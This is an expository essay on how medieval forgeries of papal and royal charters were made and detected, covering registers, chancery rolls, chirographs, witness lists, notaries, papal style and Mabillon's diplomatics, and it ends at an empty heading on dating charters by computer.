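The chapter of Milan did much the same in 1198. York had already consulted Rome in 1102, two decades before Canterbury's representatives presented their privileges without seals. The dean of York, who was in Rome with his archbishop, asked the papal chancellor what evidence the court had about the two churches. The chancellor replied that it had only what was in the register of Gregory the Great, who had given neither church authority over the other and had ranked the two archbishops by date of consecration. This account comes from a letter by the chapter of York, which had a stake in the dispute.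 If it is accurate, the court was able to answer the dean from a copy that was five hundred years old.

The rule helped only if the judge had doubts, and a good forgery raised none. It also depended on what the office remembered or had written down, and Rome had nothing to check the Evesham bulls against.

### The English chancery rolls

In 1199 King John's chancery began to keep systematic copies of the documents it sent out, or at least the earliest surviving copies date from then. The clerks wrote them on sheets of parchment sewn together into rolls. *The Chancery Rolls as a record of trans-Angevin ruling* (Woodhouse, 2022) describes the practice as apparently unique among the lay rulers of western Europe, with only the papacy as a precedent. The rolls were not purely English, because John also ruled Normandy and other parts of France until 1204 and his chancery travelled with him.

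| Roll | What the clerks copied into it | Earliest surviving roll |
|---|---|---|
| Charter rolls | Royal charters and confirmations, usually with the full witness list | 1199–1200 |
| Fine rolls | Offers of money or goods to the king in return for rights and favours | 1199–1200 |
| Close rolls | Letters sealed shut, many of them orders to officials | 1200–1201 |
| Patent rolls | Letters sealed open, including many grants | 1201–1202 |

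The series grew very large. *Enrolment in Medieval English Government* counts nearly 200 medieval charter rolls, 615 patent rolls and 360 close rolls in the National Archives. The modern edition of the close rolls of John's son Henry III fills more than 9,000 pages, including the indexes.

Even so, the clerks did not copy everything. Jean Edwards, whose 1974 thesis is still the most detailed survey of John's chancery, found genuine charters that do not appear on the charter rolls. She thought the king or the chancellor decided which letters to enter. The clerks left out certain routine writs, and when several letters dealt with the same business they usually entered only one. Vincent adds that the most secret and diplomatically sensitive letters often stayed off the rolls. Some rolls have also disappeared. No charter roll survives for the third or fourth year of John's reign, so a search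 for any charter from those years, genuine or forged, will find nothing.

Before 1199, holders of royal charters sometimes paid to have them recorded. In the 1180s they could pay the exchequer, the royal accounting office, to copy a charter into its annual accounts. The exchequer also kept separate rolls of old charters, and in 1194 the men of Beverley paid to have theirs added to one. These people probably wanted a copy in case the original was burned, lost or challenged.

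### Why enrolment began

Historians disagree about why John's chancery began keeping its own rolls. H. G. Richardson argued in 1943 that the clerks needed to track the fees people owed them, since John had just published a new scale of charges. V. H. Galbraith called this idea frivolous and credited the king himself. C. R. Cheney credited Hubert Walter, archbishop of Canterbury, who became John's chancellor in 1199 and wanted to improve the office. David Carpenter suggested in 2004 that John did not entirely trust Walter or his other chief minister and wanted a record of his own orders and grants.

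Vincent thinks the change of seal helped prompt the chancery to keep copies. Richard I's new seal, and then John's accession, led many people to have their charters reissued. The chancery decided to copy these charters, and then extended the practice to letters.

Carpenter later argued that the rolls could be older than 1199. Twelfth-century clerks already copied some writs, and earlier rolls could have been in a treasury in France when John lost most of his lands there. Vincent replied that clerks had compared John's early English and Norman rolls with one another but left no sign of comparing them with older ones. Woodhouse's study of the rolls' parchment, layout and marginal notes supports a start in 1199, probably linked to Walter's appointment.

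Detecting forged charters has little place in any of these explanations and was more of a by-product. A court could now ask whether the king's own roll contained a grant, but the rolls existed mainly for the king's business, and access depended on his officials. The rolls had their own keeper by the end of John's reign. When the older ones moved to the Temple in London in 1267, the chancery still expected to search them there. By 1631, when they were in the Tower, the standard fee for a search was ten shillings.

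Most people had little idea what the royal archives contained. In 1377 peasants on at least forty manors in southern England wrongly believed that Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, would free them from any labour service it did not mention.

### Chirographs and the third copy

A chirograph gave each party to an agreement a copy that would fit only the other party's copy. The scribe wrote the text twice on one sheet of parchment, usually with a word in large letters between the two versions, and then cut through the word. If the parties later disagreed, they could put the pieces together. A newly made piece would not fit the cut, and an altered passage would not match the other text. Even a judge who knew nothing about seals or old handwriting could make this comparison.

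Two copies were not always enough. If the pieces fitted together but one clause differed between them, a judge had to look for signs of erasure to find out who had changed it. One party could also lose his copy, or claim to have lost it.

The royal courts had used chirographs since Henry II's reign to record settlements of land disputes. Such a settlement was called a final concord, or "fine", from the Latin word for an end. On 15 July 1195 the king's court made one in three parts for the first time. According to a note on the back of the third part, which Woodhouse quotes, Hubert Walter and the king's other barons ordered this so that the treasurer could have a record to put in the Treasury. The third copy ran across the foot of the sheet, so historians call the surviving series the feet of fines.

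The third copy made forgery much harder. If a forger changed his own copy, the other party could produce a different text and the Treasury could settle which was right. To succeed, he had to alter both of the other copies as well. If he invented a concord, he had to explain why the Treasury had no foot for it. He also could not blame a fire in his own archive, as the supposed abbot Ingulf of Crowland did, because a fire at Crowland did not damage the records at Westminster.

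However, many of the disputes behind the concords were fictitious. Two people who had already agreed on a transfer of land would bring a lawsuit so that the settlement had the authority of the king's court. The third copy was excellent evidence of what they had agreed, but no evidence that they had ever quarrelled or that the person giving up the land had owned it.

### Corrupting someone else's copy

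The obvious way to falsify a record was to corrupt the official who kept it. The papal government caught several of its own staff forging documents. Besides the two men convicted in 1489, the Catholic Encyclopedia mentions Francesco Canonici, known as Mascabruno, a senior official who was about to become a cardinal when his many forgeries were discovered. The court condemned him to death in April 1652. These officials circulated false documents from inside the office rather than altering stored copies, but they had the kind of access needed to alter those copies.

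The English rolls were also untidy enough to hide a false entry. Edwards found letters that clerks had entered well out of chronological order, and others that they had written on the wrong roll, crossed out and added to the right one in a different hand. She could explain the strays only as clerical error. A dishonest late addition would have looked much the same. A foot of fine was probably harder to fake, because it had to fit two other pieces of parchment, and someone with a reason to object usually held at least one of them.

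### How much a missing entry proves

A document missing from a register may be a forgery, or the clerks may never have entered it. Its absence is stronger evidence of forgery when the register contains a larger share of the genuine documents.

Let *c* be the share of genuine documents that are in the register, and suppose that the register contains no forgeries. Someone looks up a pile of F forged and G genuine documents, so the original odds of forgery are F to G. He finds *c*G of the genuine ones. The other (1 − *c*)G are missing, as are all F forgeries, so the odds of forgery among the missing documents are F to (1 − *c*)G. These are the original odds multiplied by 1/(1 − *c*).

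For example, suppose that 200 documents in a pile of 1,000 are forged.

| Share of genuine documents in the register | Genuine documents missing | Odds of forgery multiplied by | Share of missing documents that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 640 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 100 | 96% |

If a register lists only a fifth of the genuine documents, a document's absence from it is weak evidence of forgery. Among 1,000 documents of which 200 are forged, absence raises the chance of forgery only from 20 to 24 per cent, and a judge who rejected every missing document would throw out 640 genuine ones to catch the 200 forgeries. If the register listed 99 per cent of the genuine documents, he would throw out only eight. Filling the last few gaps matters most, because going from 90 to 99 per cent makes a missing entry ten times as strong as evidence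 of forgery. The same arithmetic applies to modern databases of media files.

The true figure for the papal registers is unknown, because we can't count the letters that survive neither in the registers nor with their recipients. Poole gives no percentage. His estimate of 4,800 letters for Innocent III is about five a week over a reign of eighteen and a half years, which would have kept very few of the hundred or so scribes of the early 1260s busy. The comparison is crude because the office had grown by then, but a figure of 0.2 or lower is easy to believe.

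The figure also varied with the kind of document. A judge had reason to worry if a major ruling on church law was missing from the register, but not if a routine favour was missing because its owner had chosen not to pay the fee. Final concords after 1195 probably came closest to full coverage, because the court made the Treasury's copy along with the other two and nobody had to request it. For documents from before the registers began, or from years whose rolls are lost, *c* is zero and a failed search is not evidence of forgery. A careful forger could exploit this by giving his document an early date.

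Finding a document in a register can be useful evidence that it is genuine, even if most genuine documents were never registered. If the register contains a share *c* of genuine documents and a smaller share *f* of forgeries, finding a document there multiplies the odds that it is forged by *f*/*c*. If those shares are 20 per cent and 1 per cent, the odds fall to a twentieth of what they were. Rome's registers were therefore poor at exposing forgeries but good at clearing the genuine letters they contained, as long as very few forgeries got in.

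### Forgeries with genuine confirmations

Some forgeries did get into registers, usually because a king or pope confirmed them. For example, Karn's *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* compares Breamore Priory's forged charter of Henry I with a genuine charter of Henry II that confirms the same possessions in much the same words. The canons had apparently prepared the forgery as a model for the royal clerks to follow.

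The clerks edited the forgery as they copied it. They left out its confirmation of everything that Breamore might justly acquire in the future, a promise that Henry I's real charters never made, and removed some wording that belonged in a church document. These features should have given the forgery away, but the clerks seem to have treated them as bad drafting. They had no register of Henry I's charters to consult. The new charter cited the forgery as genuine, and the canons now had a royal grant with an authentic seal and no suspicious phrases.

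Between 1171 and 1173 the bishop of Exeter, acting as a judge for the pope, settled the dispute over Sopley church in favour of Christchurch Priory. Breamore had to hand over the records that supported its claim, but could keep any document that listed Sopley alongside its other possessions. Karn thinks this is why the forged charter still exists. There was no central record to correct, so the only way to cancel a document was to take it away from its owner.

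After 1199 a confirmation like Henry II's could have gone onto the charter roll, where clerks regularly copied confirmations as well as new grants. Anyone who searched the roll would then have found the false claim under the king's authority. The same thing happened in Rome with the forged Evesham bulls. The chancery copied Innocent III's confirmation, including both bulls, into his register. A shortened version that mentions one of the bulls went into the Decretals of Gregory IX, which judges used as law, and became a leading authority on the exemption of monasteries from their bishops.

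Innocent's chancery could be much more careful about the text of an old document. In 1213 the monks of Nonantula in northern Italy brought him three papyrus privileges from the eighth and ninth centuries, so decayed that parts of the text were missing. Innocent had a clerk copy everything still legible, in the form notaries used for public documents. The pope used the context to restore missing syllables and parts of words, but only where there was almost no doubt about the reading. The clerk wrote these additions in a different script, known as "shorn letters", so that readers could tell them from the surviving text. Where more was missing, the clerk left a blank. The finished copy went out under the pope's seal.

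Poole admired this as an anticipation of modern editing. A later reader could see which words came from the papyrus and which from Innocent, and could reject a restoration without rejecting the rest. The confirmations at Breamore and Evesham did not separate what the king or pope knew from what the petitioners had told him. The shorn letters marked only the repairs, however, so if one of the three papyri had been forged, the monks would have received an accurate copy of a forgery.

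## Did witnesses make documents trustworthy?

Witnesses made a document more trustworthy while they were alive, because a forger could not control what they would say in court. Royal and papal registers mostly covered documents that kings and popes issued. A landowner's gift to a church usually had no official copy, so the people who had seen the gift were the best check on its charter. After they died, the list of their names was a much weaker check, because anyone could have written it and nobody could question them.

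### The gift and the charter

In *'Absent' and dead charter-witnesses*, an essay on Scottish charters, Broun (2010) distinguishes a gift of land from the document that recorded it. The donor made the gift in a public ceremony, called livery of sasine, by handing over something that represented the land. The charter might follow months or years later, and the gift did not strictly need one. The witness list named people who could confirm that the gift had happened. Broun thinks that in most cases they were also there when the scribe produced the charter.

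Some communities tried to help witnesses remember a transaction. King's College London's *Early Medieval Charters* translates an eighth-century charter from Freising whose witnesses, beginning with the bishop, "were pulled by their ears", as Bavarian custom required, presumably to fix the occasion in their minds. In northern Spain before 1031, the scribe usually seems to have attended the transaction, either with a template to complete or to take notes. Someone then read the finished text aloud to the participants, who could object if the scribe had got the terms wrong.

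A private document was stronger if it had more witnesses or more distinguished ones, according to *Diplomatics*, a handbook on medieval documents (Gallo, 2024). Papal letters needed no witnesses, because the pope's authority was enough.

### Writs in the shire court

After the king's clerks sealed an English royal writ, a messenger took it to the shire court, where someone read it aloud to the county's landholders. These landholders became its witnesses. If a writ turned up years later, they could say whether they had ever heard it.

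A forger could imitate a writ, but not the audience that would have heard a genuine one read aloud. One forgery by the Lewes scribe of Westminster was worded to take effect "as soon as this present letter has been read". Wherever the evidence survives, he also gave his forged writs the narrow strip that tied a genuine one shut on its journey. The Hurley scribe left the strip off two of his, perhaps because he knew that no messenger would carry them.

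Courts could also have local people testify under oath. In Henry I's reign, two Canterbury monasteries disputed the rights over the port of Sandwich. The king ordered twelve lawful men of Dover and twelve from the Sandwich area to swear to the truth, according to a record quoted in *Forgery and the Literacy of the Early Common Law*. The verdict gave the port's toll, the customs on both banks and the ferry to the archbishop and monks of Christ Church alone. The jurors could say who had collected the tolls in their own time, but they could not have witnessed the grant of the port to Christ Church described in a charter in the name of King Cnut, who died in 1035.

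### Why William of Earley wrote to his friends

Public memory could also limit what a forger dared to write. William of Earley, who feared losing Buckland Priory's land to the crown after its prior killed the steward, seems to have faced this limit with his replacement charter.

Buckland's fifteenth-century cartulary contains two charters in William's name. In *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century*, Karn accepts the shorter one as a genuine grant from before the killing. It addresses people in general, asks for prayers for William's relatives, and has witnesses from some of the places it mentions. William may have had it read in the Somerset shire court. The longer charter, which contains the story of the gift to his uncle the archdeacon, addresses only William's friends and vassals.

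Karn suggests that William could not pretend he still owned the land, because he had given it away in public and the shire court might have testified against him. He therefore kept the gift in the story but changed who received it. In his version, the canons already living at Buckland became people who would serve God there in the future. William's friends and vassals were the audience least likely to object, and they could supply witnesses. But the charter puts Henry II and his family ahead of William's own relatives in the list of people to pray for, and Karn concludes that the king was its intended reader. Henry was much less likely than the men of Somerset to know what William had originally given.

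The address alone would not prove much, since many twelfth-century lords addressed genuine charters to their men and friends. Karn's case is stronger because the document also gives the uncle an odd role and describes the canons evasively. But the part about the shire court is an inference from the wording, and nobody is known to have asked the court what it remembered.

The story seems to have worked. After William died, his relative Reginald, bishop of Bath, repeated it in a letter, adding that William had wanted the Knights Hospitaller to have Buckland. Hospitaller nuns took over the site, probably in 1180. John of Stillingfleet, a fifteenth-century Hospitaller chronicler, wrote instead that Henry II seized the priory. Karn prefers the bishop's letter as evidence that the crown never took the land, but admits that the letter distorts the truth in places.

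### Witnesses who were not there

Donors sometimes listed people as witnesses before asking them. In one English case from the late twelfth century, the original charter survives along with the donor's original letter inviting his friends to witness it. Both documents list the names in the same order, and the same scribe seems to have written both. Probably none of the friends were present.

Scottish monks also kept such letters. The scribe who copied the charters of Newbattle Abbey noted that Mary of Hailes had made her charter in triplicate and written to the people she used as witnesses, assuming they would have agreed. He recorded a similar letter from another donor, William Noble, and the monks of Melrose copied one from the lord of Wooler in Northumberland. Broun counts only these three cases and a possible fourth among many hundreds of Scottish charters of donation.

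The monks probably wrote both the charters and the letters. Broun thinks they kept the letters to show how the absent witnesses would have known about the gifts, since a witness who told a court that he had never heard of the charter would have destroyed its credibility. He suspects that these charters were produced in a hurry, and wonders whether all of them expressed the donor's wishes. His count assumes that the scribes at Melrose and Newbattle noted every such letter, which he thinks they were careful enough to do, but charters from a house that threw its letters away would look entirely normal.

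Even when all the named witnesses had been present, the donor and the beneficiary had chosen whom to name, and a forger could name anyone. Around 1138, Westminster Abbey forged two grand charters in Edward the Confessor's name, both dated 28 December 1065, the day of the abbey's dedication. One lists thirty-three witnesses besides the king, including the queen, two archbishops and eight bishops, and the other lists forty-one. More than seventy years after the dedication, almost certainly none of them was alive to deny having been there.

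### When the witnesses died

Witnesses to genuine charters also died. Pope Alexander III (1159–1181) ruled that a document whose named witnesses have died has no force unless a "public hand" wrote it, so that it is plainly a public document, or it has an authentic seal that can prove it. The ruling is in Gregorius IX's *Decretalium compilatio*, the Decretals of 1234. The summary printed above the ruling replaces the public hand with a notary.

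The rule protected landowners against forgers who relied on dead witnesses, but that protection was only as reliable as the seal. The Westminster monks had seal matrices ready for this situation. The rule was harder on honest people whose charters had no seal, or had lost it, because they now needed other evidence.

Judges were not always sure how to treat old royal charters. In 1207 the abbeys of Cambuskenneth and Dunfermline took a dispute to arbitration, and Cambuskenneth produced a charter of King David I of Scotland, who had died in 1153. The arbitrators, who included the bishop of St Andrews, doubted whether they could accept it because all the witnesses were dead. They asked Innocent III, who replied that they could use it if people in Scotland customarily trusted this king's charters. This answer also went into the Decretals. Broun thinks the charter would probably have been useless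 to Cambuskenneth without the pope's answer.

In the thirteenth century, some scribes saw little point in preserving witnesses' names and often left them out when copying charters into cartularies. This removed evidence that would have helped later historians date the charters or expose them as false.

### Checking the dates

Historians can test a witness list by finding out when each witness took up the office that the charter gives him and when he left it or died. If everyone was present, the charter must date from after the latest appointment and before the earliest departure. If the latest appointment comes after the earliest departure, the witnesses could not all have met while holding those titles. A witness who was abroad on the stated day raises the same kind of doubt.

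A charter about the bishop of Rochester's purchase of Bromley in Kent is dated 955, but its witnesses include Oswald, archbishop of York, and Sideman, bishop of Crediton. *The Bromley Charters* dates Oswald's appointment to 972 and Sideman's to 972 or 973, so the stated date is at least seventeen years too early. One editor proposed 966, which is still too early by at least six years. Another editor, Walter de Gray Birch, dated the charter 973, and most scholars accepted this.

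With Birch's correction, the charter could still be genuine. A scribe who miscopies a date produces the same conflict as a forger who invents one, so historians need other evidence to decide between them. A Westminster charter in the name of William the Conqueror, dated 1067, contains an error that is harder to explain as miscopying. It mentions the tomb of Queen Edith, Edward the Confessor's widow, who died in 1075.

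A forger could make a witness list plausible by copying the whole list from a genuine charter. British History Online's *Two alleged charters of Bp Robert* discusses a Bath charter that sets out a complicated division of estates and is dated 1135, in the bishop's first year. Robert became bishop around 22 March 1136. Under the calendar then in use, 1135 lasted until 24 March, so he would have had about three days to settle the matter. The witnesses, however, could all have met on one occasion. The monks seem to have written the charter some years later and taken the list from a genuine one. They probably chose the early date to make it look as if the division had been in force since Robert took office and so could not be renegotiated.

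A genuine charter can look forged because it names a witness who was already dead. Humphrey of Berkeley's charter giving land at Balfeith in north-east Scotland to a church asked for prayers for the king's son Alexander, who was born on 24 August 1198. One of the witnesses was Walter Scot the elder, but Walter had given a deathbed statement to a clerk who was travelling north with invitations to a consecration on 15 February of that year. Broun concludes that Walter was dead when the scribe wrote the charter, and that the scribe had probably copied the witness list from an earlier record of the gift. Nobody would have named a dead man on purpose, since he could not vouch for anything.

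Historians disagree about another possible case. A charter of David I for Coldingham Priory is dated 3 May 1147, in the year that the king of France "went forth" to Jerusalem, but Louis VII did not leave until June. Geoffrey Barrow argued that the scribe must have written the charter in July or later, after one of its witnesses, the bishop of Glasgow, had died. On this view, the date and witnesses are those of the earlier transaction. Richard Sharpe replied that Scottish crusaders had left, or were about to leave, by 3 May, so a Scottish scribe could already have described the crusade as under way.

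### Notaries

In much of southern Europe, people paid a notary to act as a professional witness. Notaries got their authority from the pope or the emperor, usually through someone empowered to appoint them, and wrote documents such as sales, contracts and wills for private clients. The client did not need a seal, because the notary's handwriting was legally trusted. The "public hand" in Alexander III's ruling came to mean the hand of a notary.

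Each notary drew a personal sign on the documents he wrote. According to Gallo, early signs were often simple crosses, but later ones were more elaborate and distinctive. A closing statement said that he had completed the document. Some witnesses signed their names or made a cross, while others only touched the parchment, and the notary recorded that they had.

The notary's register made his work easier to check. He wrote a short draft of the parties' agreement in the register and used it to prepare the full document. If someone later questioned the document, a judge could compare it with the draft, and it was valid if the two matched. Many clients never asked for the full version, because the draft was sometimes enough. The registers belonged to the notary's family, so people could still consult them after he and the witnesses had died.

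A client who altered his own copy therefore risked exposure. A dishonest notary was a greater danger, because he controlled both the document and the draft. To deter notaries from forging, Italian cities set harsh penalties, which in some places included cutting off a hand.

Notaries were most common in Italy, southern France and Spain. In the thirteenth century, teachers at Bologna wrote handbooks of notarial practice, with models for their students to follow. In England notaries remained uncommon and worked mainly on church business. Gallo explains that people relied on seals where they did not use notaries.

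Notaries could also certify copies of older documents, and these copies had the same legal force as the originals. Gallo warns that a notary might misread an old script, or that the document in front of him might already be corrupt. The notary could vouch for his own copying, but he had not been present at the original grant.

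## Could a forgery be recognised from its wording, script and format?

An expert could often recognise a forgery from its wording, script and format if he knew many genuine documents from the same office and period. The pope's clerks knew their own recent letters that well. A judge examining a three-hundred-year-old charter usually had nothing to compare it with, and many such forgeries went undetected until later scholars had collected enough genuine documents to expose them.

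### The papal house style

Poole sets out the fixed rules that the papal chancery had for addressing people by the time of Innocent III (1198–1216). The pope called patriarchs, archbishops and bishops "venerable brother". Everyone else was a "beloved son", including a man elected bishop but not yet consecrated. Kings and emperors were instead "dearest" sons, and the clerk added "illustrious" to their titles. A letter to one person used the singular *tu*, never the more formal plural *vos*. Bishoprics and monasteries had to appear under their Latin names.

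People noticed such details. Under Eugenius III (1145–1153), the papacy stopped addressing even emperors in the plural, and at about the same time the German king Conrad III began to address the pope in the plural. In 1159 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa, annoyed with the pope, went back to the singular, and a lively quarrel followed.

A sentence in a papal letter also had to end in one of three rhythms, or patterns of stressed syllables, set by rules known as the *cursus*. Poole illustrates the rhythms with examples by the Latinist A. C. Clark, in which capitals mark the stress.

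| Ending | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Planus* | VINcla perFREgit | he broke the chains |
| *Tardus* | VINcla perFREgerat | he had broken the chains |
| *Velox* | VINculum fregeRAmus | we had broken the chain |

The break between the words had to fall where it does in these examples, and writers on the subject agreed that a full sentence should end with the *velox*. John of Gaeta, whom Urban II (1088–1099) made chancellor, brought the system into the chancery, probably from the abbey of Monte Cassino. The clerks were slow to change old formulas. The clause that forbade anyone to infringe a grant "with rash daring" broke the rules until the middle of the twelfth century, when the clerks corrected it mainly by swapping two words.

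Under Innocent III, ordinary papal letters followed the rules of prose rhythm almost perfectly, so a sentence with the wrong rhythm at its end gave an examiner reason to look again. Such an ending was weaker evidence of forgery in a privilege, where clerks kept some of the old endings, probably because owners liked their title deeds in a familiar form.

### Two letters with the wrong words

In December 1200 Innocent wrote to the archbishop of Antivari, now Bar in Montenegro, who had acted on a false papal letter. The forger had addressed the archbishop as "beloved son in Christ". Innocent was astonished that this had fooled the archbishop, since every genuine letter he had received from the pope began "venerable brother". The archbishop could have caught the mistake by comparing the greeting with those in his own letters, without any knowledge of old handwriting. Innocent explained the rules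 for using "brother", "son" and the singular, and told him to check the seal, string, parchment and style in future. This letter was later included in the Decretals of Gregory IX.

The second case, from September 1208, concerned the monks of Bourgueil in western France. A letter in the pope's name called their house "Burguol", as a French speaker would. Innocent replied that his chancery always used the Latin name, and that he knew the abbey well because its many lawsuits kept coming before him. He did not rule out that the letter had come from his own office, but thought that in that case someone had used the French name on purpose, so that he would not recognise the abbey and ask questions. An odd word could therefore expose a trick played on the chancery as well as a letter forged outside it.

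### Faults that proved nothing

According to the church lawyers' verse that begins *Forma, stylus, filum, membrana, litura, sigillum*, a document with these six features falsified is worth very little. A judge who had only a copy could check the style and some of the form, but he needed the original to check the string, parchment, erasures and seal.

The verse gives no measure of how serious a fault had to be. Innocent was stricter about some faults than others. In October 1198, weeks after he exposed the Milan letter, he examined another suspect document, found nothing wrong except a few erased letters, and declared it genuine. He wrote that such erasures should not make a wise man doubt. In 1207 he dismissed as frivolous two objections to a letter: that the capital S of *Salutem* ("greeting") had too long a tail, and that an archdeacon came before a dean.

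A wrong verdict could ruin an honest man. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, Innocent ruled in 1201 that a clerk who used a forged papal letter would lose his rank and his benefice, the church post that gave him an income, and that a layman would face excommunication. An opponent in a lawsuit therefore had good reason to look for odd strokes and corrections, and could usually find one in a handwritten letter.

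Small faults also did little to distinguish forged letters from genuine ones. A genuine letter might have erasures because a clerk in Rome had written it in a hurry, while a forger could take the time to produce a clean copy. Innocent gave more weight to mistakes in things his clerks hardly ever got wrong, such as the greeting to an archbishop.

Erasures were harder to judge than long tails because both forgers and clerks made them. Innocent's list of forgeries included a genuine letter altered by a slight erasure, but Alexander III had earlier ruled that clerks could correct the list of possessions in a privilege or the account of the facts in a letter. A forger also had most to gain from a small change to a list of possessions, so the judge had to ask whether the new word benefited the person holding the document.

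### How forgers learned the rules

To help people recognise genuine letters, writers compiled formularies, which were books of models and rules for notaries. Poole points out that these also made forgery easier, since a forger could copy the correct greeting from the book. The Decretals had the same drawback. Innocent's letter to the archbishop of Antivari showed readers how to spot a false greeting, but forgers could also use it to avoid writing one.

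Some scholars have suggested that the chancery used the rhythm of the *cursus* as a secret mark to protect ordinary letters, which lacked the signs at the foot of a privilege. Poole disagrees, because schools across western Europe soon taught the rhythm. It could have worked as a secret mark for only a short time. After that, a letter without the rhythm was still suspicious, but any educated forger could reproduce it.

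Modern scholars have also trusted the rhythm too much. In the 1890s Louis Havet argued that writers had forgotten the ancient Latin system in the seventh century and revived it, with mistakes, in the late eleventh. If so, any disputed text with the medieval rhythm had to be later than about 1080, and for some years historians accepted this as a test. But Clark and others found the medieval rhythm in Latin of the Roman period, including Cicero's informal letters to his friend Atticus. The test was based on too few texts, and could have led historians to date genuine early medieval documents to the wrong century.

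### What the Westminster scribes got right and wrong

The monks of Westminster closely studied the genuine royal writs in their archive. Genuine writs from the abbey became squarer between the late eleventh and the mid-twelfth century, and the forgeries follow the same trend more smoothly than the originals do.

The scribes also knew that handwriting had changed. Old English scribes wrote a *g* with a flat top and an s-shaped tail, known as the Insular *g*. By the twelfth century most scribes used the rounder continental form, which looks much like a modern *g*. The Westminster forgers used the Insular *g* in documents in Edward the Confessor's name but not in those in the names of Henry I and Stephen. For William the Conqueror, who reigned between Edward and Henry, the Lewes scribe mixed the two. In one Latin writ he used the Insular *g* in the words for "English" in the first two lines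 and the continental *g* further down, in *legibus* ("laws") and *cognatus* ("kinsman"). He also put an old-fashioned slanting *d* near the top. He seems to have wanted the writ to look old from the start.

The forger invented this mixture, since genuine writs of the Conqueror do not have the old *g* in their Latin. He had a sound idea of how writing had developed, but he made the writing of the 1060s and 1070s look older than it was.

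The Lewes scribe's ruled lines are another clue. Royal clerks normally wrote writs quickly on unruled parchment, but he scored guide lines on the back of the sheet with a blunt point, probably to help him keep an unfamiliar script even. In one Old English writ some of his pen strokes still wobble, as if he were drawing the letters slowly. The lines would not prove forgery on their own, because a few genuine eleventh-century writs have them, and he also ruled a charter that he wrote openly for his own abbot.

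Historians settled the matter by comparing the forgeries with that kind of everyday work, since men working in the 1150s could hardly have written for a king who died in 1066. Chaplais also traced the wording of many forgeries to Osbert of Clare, because they share ideas and phrases with his Life of King Edward. A medieval opponent could not easily have compared the documents, because the abbots' charters were scattered among the people who had received them and the forgeries were at Westminster.

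### Mistakes about how things used to be done

Thietmar, bishop of Merseburg in eastern Germany from 1009 to 1018, wrote a chronicle that is still a main source for his time. He also forged a charter in which Emperor Otto II gave his church the forest of Zweckau. The diocese had ceased to exist in 981 and reopened in 1004, and Thietmar wanted back what it had lost in between. He had a good model in a genuine charter that Otto had given Merseburg in 974.

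Thietmar's mistake was in the monogram, the design of letters standing for the ruler's name. By his day some emperors added the last stroke themselves to show their approval. In his forgery the cross-stroke is noticeably thinner than the others, as though a second person had drawn it, and his chronicle says that Otto II confirmed the charter with his own hand. Roach (2020), in *Thietmar of Merseburg*, points out that rulers began to do this regularly only in the mid-990s, under Otto III. In the 970s the scribe normally drew the whole monogram. Scholars had long known that the charter was false, but they had missed the thin stroke. Roach thinks Thietmar's contemporaries may have believed the forgery, although Otto II would not have.

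The forger at Breamore Priory made a similar mistake by writing what a churchman expected a royal grant to contain. Henry II's clerks cut the promise about future gifts and the church wording, but *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* notes other signs that they could have questioned. The charter calls Henry I duke of Normandy as well as king of England, a title that is rare in his genuine charters. The handwriting is stiff, and two strokes of the capital M in the name of a witness, Miles, hang well below the line, though royal scribes rarely took them that low.

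Medieval readers could catch mistakes that departed from current practice, but they were much worse at noticing when a document followed current practice and should not have.

### Why old forgeries lasted

A crude fake could fail a physical test. *The Expansion of Diplomatics as a Discipline* (Guyotjeannin, 1996) recounts that in 1105 Bishop Geoffroy of Amiens rubbed a suspect document hard against his clothes in front of an audience to prove that it was new. But the papal court twice overlooked a much larger fault. In 1123 the Romans laughed at Canterbury's missing seals but did not notice that privileges of that age should have been on papyrus, not parchment. In 1205 Innocent III apparently did not realise that the same was true of Evesham's bulls of Pope Constantine. He knew by 1213, when he saw the decayed papyri of Nonantula.

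Hugh the Chantor, York's chronicler, remarked that the Canterbury privileges had no flavour of the Roman style, but he does not record that the court considered the point.

The Donation of Constantine lasted longer than any of these. In it the emperor Constantine, grateful to Pope Sylvester I for curing his leprosy, supposedly gave him power over Rome, Italy and the whole western empire. Someone, probably at the papal court, wrote it in the eighth century. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla criticised its Latin in detail. Constantine refers to his officials as "satraps", a Persian title that Roman government did not use. He also lists Constantinople among the great bishoprics, though he had not yet founded the city. Valla was working for King Alfonso of Aragon, then in conflict with the pope over Naples, so he had a motive to discredit the document, but anyone could check the mistakes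 he found.

Valla knew from centuries of Latin literature how the language had changed, so he did not need an archive of Constantine's charters. The author of the Donation probably had a much weaker sense of these changes.

Petrarch had used the same approach about eighty years earlier. In 1358 or 1359, Duke Rudolf IV of Austria produced a set of forged privileges that raised his duchy's rank and freed it from the emperor's jurisdiction. They included letters supposedly from Julius Caesar and Nero. Emperor Charles IV consulted Petrarch, who observed that the Caesar letter used "we" for its author, which Caesar did not do in his letters, and gave him the title Augustus, which began with his successor. The exposure did Rudolf's family no lasting harm, and the Habsburg emperor Frederick III confirmed the privileges in the fifteenth century.

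### Mabillon's comparisons

In 1675 a Jesuit scholar, Daniel van Papenbroek, tried to draw up rules for telling true charters from false ones. Skemer (1989), in *Diplomatics and Archives*, writes that Papenbroek contested about forty Frankish royal charters at the abbey of Saint-Denis. This alarmed the Benedictines, who owned the abbey. Jean Mabillon answered for them, though he was not a neutral party, since he had once looked after the abbey's treasury.

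Mabillon spent six years studying the Saint-Denis charters and many other documents from before the thirteenth century in Benedictine archives across France. In 1681 he published *De re diplomatica*, from which diplomatics takes its name. He compared handwriting, language, punctuation, set phrases, signatures, monograms, parchment, ink, seals and dates, and noted how practice differed by place and period. He advised scholars to judge a document by all its features together, never by the script or any other single feature.

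According to Guyotjeannin, Mabillon's advance was to examine each feature separately against established references. Earlier critics had usually relied on what they found in one archive, or on widely circulated documents such as papal letters. With specimens from many archives, Mabillon could tell whether an odd spelling was a forger's slip or a habit of the king's clerks.

The book convinced Papenbroek, who praised it openly. Other Jesuits remained unconvinced, and Mabillon answered them in a supplement in 1704. Papenbroek's suspicion had some basis, since by a modern count 23 per cent of Saint-Denis's documents from before 1000 are forged or heavily altered. But he had rejected too many documents. Mabillon wanted historians and lawyers to be able to use genuine charters without hesitation, and his method served to authenticate documents as well as to identify forgeries.

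### Dating charters by computer

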